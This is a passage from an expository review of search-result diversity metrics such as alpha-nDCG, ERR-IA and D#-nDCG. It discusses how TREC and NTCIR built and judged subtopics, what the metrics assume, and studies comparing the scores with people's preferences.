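To try the measure on a full collection, Clarke and colleagues adapted TREC's 2006 question answering data, which has 75 series of questions, each about a single target such as a company. They used each target as a query and took the nuggets from its questions, with one nugget for each ordinary question and one for each possible answer to a list question. They left out the last question in each series, which asked for any other information. Each query had between 7 and 56 nuggets, with an average of 17.12.

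TREC's official judgements recorded 3,243 cases of a document containing a nugget, but they were incomplete. Clarke and colleagues filled the gaps using text patterns, distributed with the collection, that pick out likely answers. On documents with official judgements, the patterns found 99% of the answers, but only 36% of their matches were correct. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggested that α might be 0.36. This interprets α as the accuracy of the judgements, but not quite consistently, because the experiments combined pattern matches with official judgements, which were presumably more reliable, and a single α can't describe both.

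The first experiment compared the ideal ranking with its reverse, which orders the relevant documents greedily to make the score as low as possible. Both rankings put every relevant document ahead of every irrelevant one, so a measure based only on relevance would give both a perfect score. The gap between their alpha-nDCG scores widened as alpha rose.

The second experiment tested pseudo-relevance feedback, a common technique in which the system searches once, assumes the top results are relevant, adds some of their words to the query and searches again. Earlier work had led Clarke and colleagues to suspect that this might reduce novelty, which is plausible because an expanded query tends to find more documents like those the first search found.

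They compared a BM25 ranking with two versions of feedback:

| Alpha | Effect of feedback on alpha-nDCG |
|---|---|
| 0 | Improvement, statistically significant at most ranks |
| 0.5 | No measured improvement |
| Above 0.5 | Loss, not statistically significant |

Whether feedback appeared to help thus depended on the choice of alpha, but the results don't establish that it does harm. Clarke and colleagues write in their introduction that feedback usually brings a significant gain under traditional measures and that "the opposite is true" under theirs. This overstates a loss that could be due to chance. The alpha they had derived from the patterns, 0.36, is also below the range where losses appeared, so feedback might still have looked mildly useful at that value.

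### Doubts about the model

Clarke and colleagues wrote that many of their assumptions could be seriously criticized, and singled out the assumption that nuggets are independent. A person interested in a cruise company may welcome any fact about it, but somebody who types "UPS" to track a parcel does not want facts about power supplies. Weighting all nuggets equally makes this problem worse. If the assessors list twelve nuggets about the University of Puget Sound and four about the parcel service, a thorough page on the university earns three times the gain of a thorough page on the parcel service, although far fewer people want it. The general model allows different probabilities for different nuggets, and later metrics assign a probability to each intent, but alpha-nDCG as Clarke and colleagues tested it has no such weights.

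Seeing a fact twice may make a reader more confident in it. Clarke and colleagues note that the partial credit for repetitions tacitly accounts for this. However, confirmation is worth most when it comes from an independent source, and the formula gives the same credit to an independent report as to a copy of the first article.

They also worried that the list of nuggets was too short. In theory, the nuggets cover everything anyone might want from the query, potentially thousands or millions of items, but the experiment averaged about 17. Their partial answer is that a listed nugget is a sign that the document also contains unlisted ones. For example, an article that names the cruise company's island probably says something else about it, and a later article with the same name may add different details. This is another reason to give repetitions some credit, though it works less well for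 a text that only mentions the name.

Clarke and colleagues normalise cumulative gain by dividing it by the ideal score, but they cite a study of web search results by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough in which unnormalised cumulative gain agreed better with users' satisfaction. They left the unnormalised version for later work.

### How alpha became one half

The 2008 paper does not recommend a value for alpha. It uses 1/2 in the cruise example, suggests 0.36 for the patterns, and plots the feedback results across the whole range. The value of 0.5 became standard when TREC started a diversity task the following year. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*, by Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff, lists alpha-nDCG as one of the task's two measures and refers readers to the 2008 paper for the details. It states that alpha was 0.5 but gives no reason. NIST also made 0.5 the default in its program.

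Other researchers then also set alpha to 0.5. Leelanupab, Zuccon and Jose described this as common practice in *A Query-Basis Approach to Parametrizing Novelty-Biased Cumulative Gain* (2011). *Sudden Death* uses 0.5 for recommendations and justifies it with a citation. Liu and colleagues still treat it as a standard setting in 2026. They also note that two newer evaluation toolkits reuse NIST's routine for the ideal ranking.

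If alpha measures the accuracy of assessors' judgements, a value of 0.5 would mean that half of their positive judgements are wrong. That is hard to believe, because the assessors read each page and compared it with a written description of the subtopic. In practice, then, the standard value of 0.5 is a guess that seeing a nugget a second time is worth half as much to readers as seeing it the first time.

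Leelanupab and colleagues object that when α is 0.5, the measure favours systems that repeat subtopics over systems that find new ones. For example, a document with five nuggets that have each appeared once before scores 5 × 1/2 = 2.5, while a document with two new nuggets scores 2. The second document scores higher only if α is above 0.6. The α needed rises with the number of nuggets that one document can repeat. Suppose a query has 17 nuggets, about the average in the 2008 experiment, and one article has covered 16 of them. A page with only the missing nugget scores higher than a copy of that article only if α is above 15/16, or about 0.94. If the query has five nuggets and the first article has covered four, α must be above 0.75.

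Leelanupab and colleagues therefore propose a separate threshold for each query. A follow-up, *A comprehensive analysis of parameter settings for novelty-biased cumulative gain* (2012), applied the thresholds to rankings submitted to TREC in 2009 and 2010. It found that the thresholds made the measure more intuitive and more robust without reducing its ability to tell systems apart.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what alpha means. If alpha is the accuracy of judgements and really is 0.5, each repeated nugget has an even chance of being new to the reader, so five repeated nuggets are worth more than two new ones. If the assessors are reliable and the aim is to cover the subtopics, preferring the five repeated nuggets is a fault, most likely to affect queries with long lists of nuggets.

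## Choosing and judging subtopics in TREC and NTCIR

Alpha-nDCG works with any list of subtopics, but the scores change with the list. TREC began running diversity tasks for web search in 2009, and NTCIR in 2011. TREC's organisers took subtopics from a search engine's logs and fixed them before anyone submitted results. NTCIR's organisers instead collected suggestions from the competing systems, then had people sort and vote on them.

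### Subtopics from search logs

TREC's Web Track used ClueWeb09, a crawl of about a billion web pages from January and February 2009. In their overview of the first year, Clarke and colleagues describe drawing topics from a sample of 200 queries in a commercial search engine's log for January 2009, with a preference for queries of medium popularity. Very common queries such as "ebay" are too easy, since most people who type them want one particular site, and very rare queries may identify a person.

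An algorithm then looked for the different things people meant by each query. It collected other queries that people tended to type in the same session, then repeated this step to widen the set. It linked two queries if people had clicked on the same page for both, dropped any query that wasn't linked to the original directly or through other queries, and grouped the rest into clusters.

For "the current", the algorithm produced eight clusters, each a list of words. NIST used them to write four subtopics, which are requests for the home pages of a Minnesota radio programme, a newspaper in New Jersey, a newspaper in Hartford and a magazine in San Antonio. Three of the clusters contain New Jersey place names and two mention Hartford, so the writers evidently merged some. All four subtopics are about media outlets, and none covers electric or ocean currents.

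The 50 finished topics have three to eight subtopics each, with an average of 4.9. The organisers labelled each topic as ambiguous or faceted. "The current" is ambiguous, because a person who wants the radio programme presumably has no interest in the San Antonio magazine. "Volvo" is faceted, because one person might want several of its subtopics: the company's home page, reviews of one model, trucks for sale, dealers and spare parts.

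NIST completed the subtopic lists before releasing the queries, but participants saw only the queries until they had submitted their results, so they couldn't tailor their systems to the lists. Assessors then gave each document a yes-or-no judgment for each subtopic, based on whether it satisfied that need.

Subtopics from a log reflect what people search for, but they may favour commercial search engines, which learn from similar logs. One of the organisers submitted the 50 queries to a major commercial engine as a baseline, and kept only results from the smaller, 50-million-page part of the collection. This list scored 0.369 on alpha-nDCG at rank 10, while the best participant using the same pages scored 0.282. The commercial engine may have scored higher simply because it was better.

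### Subtopics from the competing systems

NTCIR's INTENT task ran twice, and its successor, IMine, ran at the next two meetings, with topics in English, Chinese and Japanese. Sakai, Dou and colleagues describe the second round of INTENT in *Overview of the NTCIR-10 INTENT-2 Task*. For each query, a system returned a ranked list of more specific queries. "harry potter philosophers stone movie" was acceptable for "harry potter", but "harry potter hp" was not, because it doesn't narrow the search.

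The organisers pooled the top 40 strings from every submission. One assessor per topic grouped strings with the same meaning into clusters and labelled each cluster. Ten assessors then voted separately on whether each cluster was important. The organisers kept up to nine clusters per topic, which they called intents, and estimated each intent's probability from the votes. For the topic "the beatles rock band", the intents were music, songs and history, with a probability of 0.16 each, and albums, photos, instruments and members, with 0.13 each.

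In a separate part of the task, systems ranked documents. Two assessors independently judged each pooled document against each intent, and the organisers combined the two judgements into one of five grades, from L0 (irrelevant) to L4.

| | TREC Web Track, 2009 | NTCIR INTENT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of subtopics | Clusters of queries in a search log | Suggestions from competing systems |
| Who settled the list | NIST, before releasing the queries | One assessor per topic, then ten voters |
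| Subtopics per topic | 3 to 8 | Up to 9 |
| Weights | Equal | Estimated from votes |
| Judgements | Yes or no | Five grades |

In *CoverageBench*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) credit the NTCIR tasks with three advances over TREC: estimated probabilities, metrics that use them, and an unbounded set of subtopics. The third is not quite right for INTENT-2, which limited each topic to nine intents. The first round had allowed up to 24, but the organisers lowered the limit because the first page of search results has room for only about ten links. That space is unrelated to how many things people may want from a query.

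### ERR-IA and D#-nDCG

Sakai (2013) points out in *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents* that the original alpha-nDCG cannot use intent probabilities or relevance grades. ERR-IA, which became TREC's main diversity measure in 2010, and D#-nDCG, the main measure at NTCIR, can use both.

ERR stands for expected reciprocal rank. It models a person who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying document. If that happens at rank j, the score is 1/j, and ERR is the average over all the places where the person might stop. The intent-aware version, ERR-IA, calculates ERR separately for each intent and then takes a weighted average. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Coverage-based search result diversification*, give a formula equivalent to

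ERR-IA@k = Σᵢ P(i) · Σⱼ (1/j) · R(j,i) · ∏ₘ﹤ⱼ (1 − R(m,i))

P(i) is the probability of intent i, and R(j,i) is the probability that the document at rank j satisfies a person with that intent. R rises with the document's grade. The product is the probability that none of the earlier documents satisfied the person.

With yes-or-no judgements and R set to 0.5 for a relevant document, ERR-IA halves the credit for each repetition, as alpha-nDCG does with α at 0.5. But ERR-IA discounts much more steeply by rank. A document at rank 10 keeps 10% of its value in ERR-IA and 29% in alpha-nDCG.

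In *Analysis of Various Evaluation Measures for Diversity*, Chandar and Carterette measured the effect of this difference with simulated rankings of the documents that TREC judged in 2009. They varied precision and subtopic recall independently, and found that subtopic recall explained 52% of the variation in alpha-nDCG but only 29% in ERR-IA. In a further simulation, they varied how far down the list a ranking reached its full subtopic recall, which explained 16% of the variation in alpha-nDCG and 29% in ERR-IA.

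D#-nDCG (read "D-sharp") comes from Sakai and Song (2011), in *Evaluating Diversified Search Results Using Per-Intent Graded Relevance*. It starts from a single gain for each document, the global gain:

GG(j) = Σᵢ P(i) · g(j,i)

where g(j,i) is the gain for the document's grade on intent i. D-nDCG is ordinary nDCG with this gain. The ideal ranking simply sorts the documents by global gain, so nobody needs a greedy approximation. But global gain doesn't depend on the documents higher up, so D-nDCG has no penalty for repetition. Sakai and Song therefore combine it with intent recall, or I-rec, which is subtopic recall under another name:

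D#-nDCG@k = γ · I-rec@k + (1 − γ) · D-nDCG@k

NTCIR set γ to 0.5.

Suppose the query "UPS" has three intents, with invented probabilities of 60% for the parcel company, 25% for power supplies and 15% for the university. Assessors have judged five pages. For the parcel intent, the company's home page has grade 4, and its tracking and price pages have grade 3. For the power-supply intent, an article has grade 3, and for the university intent, the university's home page has grade 4. Let the gain equal the grade, and let R be a fifth of the grade. One system returns the three parcel pages, home page first. The other returns the parcel company's home page, the power-supply article and the university's home page, in that order.

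| | Parcel pages only | One page per meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ERR-IA@3 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| I-rec@3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| D-nDCG@3 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| D#-nDCG@3 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Under ERR-IA, the parcel home page adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the score of both lists. The tracking page at rank 2 adds only 0.6 × ½ × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.036, because 80% of the people looking for the parcel company have already stopped. The power-supply article at rank 2 instead adds 0.25 × ½ × 0.6 = 0.075.

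The three parcel pages form the ideal ranking for D-nDCG because their global gains are 2.4, 1.8 and 1.8, while the other two pages have gains of 0.75 and 0.6. The mixed list scores higher on D#-nDCG only because of its I-rec. If all three meanings had equal weight, the mixed list would also have the higher D-nDCG, at 0.98 compared with 0.92.

Probabilities and grades affect the whole ERR-IA score but only half of the D#-nDCG score, because the other half, I-rec, gives a marginally relevant page for the 15% meaning as much credit as an excellent page for the 60% meaning. However, Sakai notes that intent-aware measures tend to reward systems that concentrate on popular intents. They also rarely reach 1, even when normalised, because a single ranking can hardly be ideal for every intent. Clarke, Craswell and colleagues (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of Cascade Measures for Novelty and Diversity*,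 tested ERR-IA and similar measures on the 2009 data. They found that these measures reward a balance of novelty and precision, as intended, but still advised evaluators to report several kinds of measure.

### When repetition is useful

Whether the tracking and price pages should earn credit depends on what the person wants. Someone who only wants to reach the parcel company's home page has a navigational intent and needs nothing after the first result. If the person wants to learn about the company's services, the intent is informational and the other pages may help. Sakai argues that alpha-nDCG suits navigational intents because it discounts repetition, while D#-nDCG suits informational ones because it adds up the gain from several relevant pages.

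His variant, DIN-nDCG, counts the gain from every relevant page for an informational intent, but only from the first relevant page for a navigational one. If the parcel intent is navigational, the parcel-only list falls from 1.00 on D-nDCG to 0.54 on DIN-nDCG, while the mixed list stays at 0.72. No order of these five pages can score above 0.72, because the denominator still includes the gain from the repeated parcel pages. Sakai accepts a maximum below 1 to keep the measure simple.

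DIN-nDCG needs a label for every intent, and people often disagree about the labels. At INTENT-2, five assessors labelled each intent and were told to call it navigational if a single item or website would fully satisfy the person. Sakai and colleagues report that agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.49 for the Chinese intents and only 0.21 for the Japanese ones. The organisers used the navigational label only when at least four of the five assessors agreed on it, because the label cancels the credit for all later pages.

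A navigational intent can have more than one relevant page. Sakai's experiments used 24 of the 2009 TREC topics, with 31 navigational and 68 informational intents. Assessors had found 198 relevant documents for the navigational intents, an average of just over six each, compared with about 36 each for the informational intents.

### Is the list complete?

Clarke and colleagues describe TREC's subtopics as "representative, not exhaustive", and the people who wrote them avoided strange and unusual meanings where they could. A page can therefore be relevant to the query as a whole but match none of the subtopics, and so receive no credit in the diversity task. These omissions matter little if they affect all systems alike, but a system that is good at finding unusual meanings loses more credit than the others.

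Assessors also found no relevant document for 18.1% of the subtopics, and only half of the 50 topics had a relevant document for every subtopic. The scoring program ignores subtopics without relevant documents. This is reasonable for a search engine, which can't return a page that isn't in the collection. But a language model might write about such a subtopic from what it learned in training, and it would get no credit under the same rule.

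NTCIR's lists of intents depend on who takes part, since voters only see intents that a system has suggested. An error at INTENT-2 gave some idea of how much a gap can matter. After releasing the official results, Sakai and colleagues discovered that the English answer files had omitted more than 1,000 of the 5,410 accepted strings. They corrected the files and rescored the 34 submissions. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings by D#-nDCG was 0.914, which means that about 24 of the 561 pairs of submissions swapped order, if there were no ties. Both versions had the same intents, so the changes came only from missing phrasings.

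Sakai and colleagues call the collections for subtopic mining "basically not reusable", because a later system may phrase a subtopic in words that no assessor has seen. The acceptable answers are a list of strings, and nobody can write down every such string in advance, which is also true of generated answers.

Document collections are easier to reuse, but a document still has to be in the pool to count as relevant. For the first INTENT round, assessors judged only the top 20 documents from each submission. A later study found that systems that had not contributed to the pool scored too low on the Chinese collection. The organisers raised the depth to 40 for the second round, but only one outside team took part in its Japanese document ranking, so the pool there came from very few systems.

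### Are subtopics independent?

Most diversity metrics add up the credit for each subtopic separately. As Zheng and colleagues state, this assumes that subtopics cover different information and are independent of each other. The original derivation of alpha-nDCG also assumes independence.

TREC's labels conflict with the assumption, since the meanings of an ambiguous topic exclude each other. The scoring formulas don't use the labels, so they treat ambiguous and faceted topics alike. ERR-IA fits ambiguous topics better because its intent probabilities add up to 1, which assumes that each person has exactly one intent. That assumption doesn't fit a car buyer who wants both reviews and a dealer.

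Subtopics can also be related in meaning. *Evaluating Search Result Diversity using Intent Hierarchies* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "bobcat", a topic from 2010 with four official subtopics, three about a company that makes tractors and one about the wild animal. One submission to TREC covered all three company subtopics and missed the animal, while another covered two company subtopics and the animal. Both had a subtopic recall of 3/4, and D#-nDCG was 0.0013 higher for the submission that missed the animal.

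Wang and colleagues arranged the subtopics in a tree. The top level separates the company from the animal, and lower levels separate tractors from the company's home page and then the different needs concerning tractors. Their node recall is the share of the tree's nodes, excluding the root, that a list covers. The submission with both meanings covers eight of the nine nodes and scores 0.89, while the other covers six and scores 0.67.

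Wang and colleagues found related subtopics that they could group into a tree for 105 of TREC's 250 topics from 2009 to 2013. Building a tree took them about three minutes per topic, and they could reuse the existing relevance judgements because a page relevant to a lower node is also relevant to the nodes above it.

The evidence that trees improve evaluation is weaker. On the 105 topics, 40.5% of pairs of submissions differed significantly under the best of Wang and colleagues' new measures, compared with 38.9% under D#-nDCG. The new measures also agreed more often with node recall about which of two lists was more diverse, but Wang and colleagues expected this because node recall is a component of the new measures. The bobcat example is more persuasive than either statistic because readers can see that one list omits a whole meaning.

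### Are subtopics equally important?

TREC gave every subtopic the same weight. Clarke and colleagues partly justify this by choosing subtopics of roughly similar popularity, but that choice means the task doesn't test how well a system handles a query with one dominant meaning and several minor ones.

NTCIR's votes allow unequal weights but don't measure popularity directly, because the assessors voted on whether an intent was important. All ten might call both the parcel company and the university important meanings of "UPS", even if they knew that far more people wanted the parcel company. The narrow range in the Beatles example, from 0.13 to 0.16, may reflect this kind of voting as much as similar demand.

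Unequal weights do not necessarily help a metric tell systems apart. Sakai compared all 190 pairs of 20 TREC submissions, first with equal weights and then with invented weights in which each intent had half the probability of the one before. D#-nDCG found significant differences for 29.5% of the pairs with equal weights and 30.0% with unequal weights, a difference of one pair. The comparison doesn't test which system was better for users, so it is not a reason to ignore weights that come from good data.

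### Is presence a matter of yes or no?

TREC's assessors could only judge a page as relevant or not relevant to each subtopic. Sakai and Song later obtained graded judgements for the 2009 data. In the subset Sakai used, 1,465 of the 2,635 relevant judgements had the highest grade, while 507 marked the page as only partially relevant. A binary scheme that accepts all of these treats partially and highly relevant pages the same.

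Graded judgements depend on assessors applying the grades consistently, but the distribution of grades at INTENT-2 differed widely between languages. The top grade made up 1.5% of the relevant judgements for the Chinese documents and 16.4% for the Japanese. The Japanese pages may have been better, or their assessors more generous. Each grade combines two people's judgements, so the distribution also depends partly on how often they agreed. Comparisons between systems on the same topics can still be valid, but average scores for the two languages are not comparable.

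There is no similar check on the clusters. Only one assessor sorted the strings for each topic, so we can't tell from the results how often a second assessor would have divided the query the same way.

### The level of detail

Dividing a query into different subtopics can change which of two lists scores higher, even if the documents and all the judgements stay the same. Suppose a query has five subtopics, A to E. List X covers A and B, so its subtopic recall is 2/5, or 0.4. List Y covers C, D and E and scores 0.6. If the assessor decides that A is too broad and splits it into three subtopics, all of which X covers, X then covers four of seven subtopics and scores 0.57, while Y covers three and scores 0.43.

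| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Five subtopics | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A split into three | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Neither list has changed, so a reader would get the same information from each as before. Neither version of the subtopics is wrong, since a person who needs only a general idea of A might prefer the shorter list and a specialist might prefer the longer one.

The bobcat topic has the same problem. A list of pages about the company alone can reach a subtopic recall of 0.75, while a list about the animal alone can reach only 0.25. If the writers had given the company one subtopic and the animal three, say its habitat, diet and appearance, the scores would be reversed. With one subtopic for each meaning, both lists would score 0.5.

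Probabilities can remove the effect, but only if the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the original subtopic. If A had a probability of 0.2 and each part gets a third of that, X still covers 40% of the total weight. ERR-IA also stays the same, provided that every page is as good for each part as it was for A. TREC's equal weights would instead give the three parts a combined weight of 3/7, up from 1/5. NTCIR's votes may also raise A's total weight, because assessors who vote on each part separately may consider every part as important as they considered A. The parts would also take up three of the nine places. Probabilities can't remove the effect from I-rec, which makes up half of D#-nDCG, because I-rec doesn't weight subtopics.

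It is hard to say how often this changes the results of a real evaluation. INTENT-2 used the 50 English queries from TREC's 2012 Web Track, and its organisers made their own list of 392 intents, almost eight per query, independently of TREC's subtopics. Scoring the same search results against both lists would have shown how much the choice of list matters, but INTENT-2 did not include document ranking in English, so nobody judged any pages against the new intents.

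A tree of subtopics lets an evaluator score several levels of detail at once, but someone has to decide its shape. Wang and colleagues found that their measures worked better after they extended the short branches so that every official subtopic was at the same depth. Without the extra nodes, a subtopic in a branch with further divisions counted at two levels, while an undivided one counted only once.

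## Diversity scores and people's preferences

ERR-IA and D#-nDCG sometimes rank the same two result pages in opposite orders. Measuring how often metrics agree doesn't show which one is right. Several researchers have therefore shown people pairs of result pages, asked which they prefer, and checked whether the preferred page has the higher score.

### Fifteen assessors and 1,127 pairs

Sakai and Zeng (2020), in *Diversified Search Evaluation Measures That Align with User Perception*, tested 21 diversity metrics this way. They used rankings that 15 systems submitted for 100 Japanese queries in the first INTENT round, at NTCIR-9. Matching each system with every other on each query gives 10,500 pairs of top-ten lists. They kept only pairs that differed by at least 0.1 in both precision and I-rec, the share of intents covered. After they removed pages with technical problems, 1,127 pairs on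 43 queries remained.

Fifteen computing students at Waseda University judged every pair. They saw the query and the two lists side by side, but not the intents. For relevance, they chose the list that was more relevant to the query overall. For diversity, they imagined that several people had typed the same query and chose the list likely to satisfy more of them.

The agreement rate for a pair is the share of assessors who chose the list with the higher score. If nine of the 15 chose it, the rate is 0.6. Unlike a majority vote, the rate distinguishes a unanimous choice from an 8–7 split. Sakai and Zeng averaged the rate over all pairs and calculated the same average for each assessor's own choices.

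| | Diversity choices | Relevance choices | Same choice for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best assessor | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.772 |
| D#-nDCG | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.748 |
| I-rec | 0.728 | 0.702 | 0.733 |
| RBU | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.731 |
| Median assessor | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| nDCG-IA | 0.702 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| D-nDCG | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.710 |
| ERR-IA | 0.683 | 0.679 | 0.697 |
| Worst assessor | 0.599 | 0.638 | 0.620 |

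The last column counts only assessors who gave the same answer to both questions, about 13 per pair. nDCG-IA is the intent-aware version of nDCG. RBU, or rank-biased utility, comes from the 2018 axiomatic analysis that found formal faults in subtopic recall (I-rec). Its designers built it to satisfy their formal requirements, but it matched people's choices no better than I-rec did. Alpha-nDCG was not among the 21 metrics.

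Sakai and Zeng tested the differences with a method that accounts for multiple comparisons. On the diversity choices, D#-nDCG was significantly better than nDCG-IA, D-nDCG, ERR-IA and the median assessor. It was also the only metric that the best assessor did not significantly beat. Its small lead over I-rec was not significant. On the relevance choices, the best assessor beat every metric, and D#-nDCG was still significantly better than nDCG-IA and ERR-IA. Sakai and Zeng recommend D#-nDCG and its relatives over intent-aware metrics. They think ERR-IA's rates were low because it does not account for how much relevant information a page contains.

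D#-nDCG compares better with the assessors than the table shows, because each assessor's rate includes agreement with their own vote, one of the 15. Without that vote, the rate on diversity for the assessor who agreed most with the group drops from 0.754 to about 0.737, almost the same as D#-nDCG's 0.735.

However, the differences between metrics are small. D#-nDCG's advantage over ERR-IA on diversity is 0.052, equivalent to less than one extra assessor per pair. The test also treats the 1,127 pairs as separate observations, although they come from only 43 queries and 15 systems, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are. The selection of pairs also favoured I-rec, because Sakai and Zeng had removed all pairs of lists that covered the same number of intents. I-rec ties on such pairs, and they are common in an ordinary evaluation.

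The assessors' two sets of choices were also very similar. For each question, Sakai and Zeng subtracted the votes for one list from the votes for the other. The correlation between the two margins was 0.898, so a list that won clearly on relevance usually won clearly on diversity.

One explanation is that good systems tend to do well on both relevance and diversity. Chandar and Carterette sorted the 48 submissions to TREC's 2009 diversity task into three levels of precision and three levels of subtopic recall. Forty-one submissions had the same level on both, and none was high on one and low on the other. Another explanation is that the assessors couldn't easily judge diversity separately, because nobody had told them what the different intents were. They did make some distinction, since D-Q, a metric that rewards relevance and has no separate term for coverage, matched their relevance choices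 best of all 21 metrics but came second to last at matching their diversity choices. Pairs in which one list had higher precision and the other covered more intents would give a clearer answer.

### One person for each subtopic

In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (2010), Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues first ran a pilot in which they showed people only an ambiguous query. People could not reliably judge the results for several meanings at once, so for the main experiment they gave each person one subtopic from TREC's 2009 diversity task and asked which of two lists was better for that need. They combined the votes for all the subtopics to find the preferred list for the whole topic.

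The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some comparisons were traps that paired a relevant list with results for an unrelated topic. Of the 342 workers, 46 failed a trap and were excluded. The remaining 296 compared 79 pairs of lists on 30 topics. Both lists in a pair had the same number of relevant documents in the top ten, so workers could not have preferred the more diverse list simply because it had more relevant documents.

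Excluding one pair with tied scores, people preferred the list with the higher alpha-nDCG in 50 of 78 pairs (64%) and the other list in 24, and the lists tied in four. Subtopic recall did slightly better, matching people's preferences in 54 pairs (69%). Alpha-nDCG matched preferences in 69% of pairs when the two lists' scores were far apart and 60% when they were close, but this difference was not significant. The experiment is good evidence that diversity scores predict preferences better than chance, but it has too few pairs to show which metric predicts them best.

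The votes on single subtopics help explain why a simple count of subtopics did well. In 122 of 250 comparisons, one list had nothing relevant to the worker's subtopic in its top ten, and people preferred the other list in 72% of these cases. When both lists had something relevant, people preferred the one with the higher nDCG only 58% of the time and the one with the higher precision 49% of the time. People evidently cared more about whether a list addressed their need at all than about how many relevant pages it had.

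Few workers mentioned variety when they explained their choices. Of the 1,307 comments that Sanderson and colleagues categorized, 66 concerned the range of results and 11 concerned duplication. Workers had little reason to mention either, because each had a single need by design. A diverse list helped them only by including something on their own subtopic.

### What to read next

Alpha-nDCG also makes assumptions about a person who reads several documents on one subject. *What Qualities Do Users Prefer in Diversity Rankings?* (Chandar and Carterette, 2012) tested three of these assumptions on Mechanical Turk. Workers saw a news article about one subtopic and chose which of two others they would like to read next. The instructions asked for the article with the most new information, but did not mention subtopics.

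The topics were unambiguous requests with several parts, such as the locations of recent earthquakes, where each country is a subtopic. Each comparison used four topics, with four sets of articles per topic and five workers per set, for 80 choices. The table also shows the gains that alpha-nDCG assigns to the two options when α is 0.5.

| Options after an article on subtopic 1 | Workers choosing the first option | Gains |
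|---|---|---|
| Subtopic 2, or subtopic 1 again | 36 of 80 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Subtopics 1 and 2, or subtopic 2 alone | 50 of 80 | 1.5 and 1 |
| Subtopics 2 and 3, or subtopic 2 alone | 58 of 80 | 2 and 1 |

The last two results are statistically significant and fit the metric. The first result does not fit it, because workers showed no overall preference for a new subtopic. Setting α to 0, which removes the penalty for repetition, would fit all three results better. The options in the first row would then tie, and in each of the other rows the first option would have twice the gain of the second.

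The preference for new subtopics varied by topic. For childhood obesity, 14 of 20 choices went to the new subtopic, while for earthquakes 15 of 20 went to the old one. A second article on the same earthquake may have better information about the magnitude or the damage, so workers who chose it may still have been following the instruction to look for new information.

However, the workers' answers to a trap question raise doubts about this result. When one of the options was an exact copy of the article they had just read, they chose the copy more than half the time. Chandar and Carterette tentatively conclude that people want some redundancy. They also mention that workers had up to 15 articles on a page and were probably skimming. Skimming is the more convincing explanation, because a copy can't contain anything new. If workers failed to recognise a copy, they may also have failed to notice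 which of two articles introduced a new subtopic.

Readers may also want more on the subtopics they already care about, a point Clarke and colleagues drew from Xu and Yin's *Novelty and topicality in interactive information retrieval* (2008). In *Directed Novelty and Redundancy in Information Retrieval*, Tan (2023) calls this directed novelty and uses "undirected novelty" for any relevant information that earlier documents did not contain. Tan reports Yin's objection that undirected novelty assumes people fully absorb each document they read.

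Someone worried about relatives in Iran may want three articles on the earthquake there and none on earthquakes elsewhere. If the subtopics are countries and α is 0.5, three articles on Iran score 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 before the discount for rank, while one article on each of three countries scores 3. Using individual facts as subtopics would give the articles on Iran full credit for new details, but new details about Algeria would count just as much. A metric for directed novelty would also need data on which country the reader cares about.

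### Scores without a list of subtopics

A researcher can calculate scores directly from people's choices instead of testing assumptions about subtopics. Chandar and Carterette proposed such measures in *Preference based evaluation measures for novelty and diversity* (2013). In *Novelty and Diversity in Search Results* (2014), Chandar explains how they work and tests them on a larger scale.

As in the 2012 experiment, workers choose between two documents after seeing a third. The value of document B after document A is the fraction of times workers chose B when it was offered after A. For a document further down the list, Chandar takes either the average or the minimum of its values after each earlier document. If workers chose a document 80% of the time after one earlier document and 20% after another, its value is 0.5 by the average and 0.2 by the minimum. The full score, nPrf, is the sum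 of these values, weighted by how far people are likely to read, divided by the highest possible sum.

Workers can prefer a page because it is easier to read or more recent, and nobody has to write a list of subtopics. If many workers want the same meaning of a query, pages on that meaning gain value without anyone estimating how likely that meaning is.

One hundred documents form 161,700 groups of three, and Chandar estimated that collecting five judgements per group would cost over $161,000 for a single query. He therefore took a random sample of 100 groups for each of ten queries from TREC's 2012 Web Track and had five workers judge each group. After he discarded the work of people who failed trap questions, 3,623 of the 5,000 judgements remained.

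Chandar also worked out which document a worker would choose if only TREC's subtopics mattered. The workers' choices matched these predictions 61.8% of the time, even though he counted any preference as a match when the prediction was a tie. Subtopics therefore explain only part of what people prefer, although some of the mismatch must come from careless answers.

The new scores still ranked the 48 systems in roughly the same order as the older metrics. Kendall's tau with alpha-nDCG was 0.74, which means that about 87% of pairs of systems were in the same order, if there were no ties. It was 0.73 with ERR-IA and 0.62 with subtopic recall. Chandar calls these correlations good, because a perfect match would mean that the new measure added nothing, and a very low correlation would mean that it missed relevance and novelty. But the correlations don't show that nPrf is the better measure, since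 he did not ask people to compare whole result pages.

Sakai and Zeng made that comparison for other preference-based measures in *Retrieval Evaluation Measures that Agree with Users' SERP Preferences*, a longer account of their study. They collected 119,646 choices between individual documents for 894 of their pairs of result pages. Despite the extra work, measures based on these choices matched the assessors' relevance preferences slightly less well than ordinary nDCG did. The comparison did not test novelty, the reason for Chandar's more complicated design.

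Preference scores are also hard to reuse. A page that was not in any of the groups has no score until people compare it with others. The same is true of a newly generated answer, so a researcher would have to collect new choices for each set of outputs.

### Preferring a page and benefiting from it

Sanderson and colleagues warn that choosing between two lists only simulates searching. It doesn't show whether people are more satisfied with the preferred list or complete their tasks more effectively. In an earlier experiment they cite, Smith and Kantor gave 36 people information-gathering tasks on either a normal search engine or a version that started its results at rank 300. People with the worse engine were about as successful at finding relevant items, apparently because they entered more queries.

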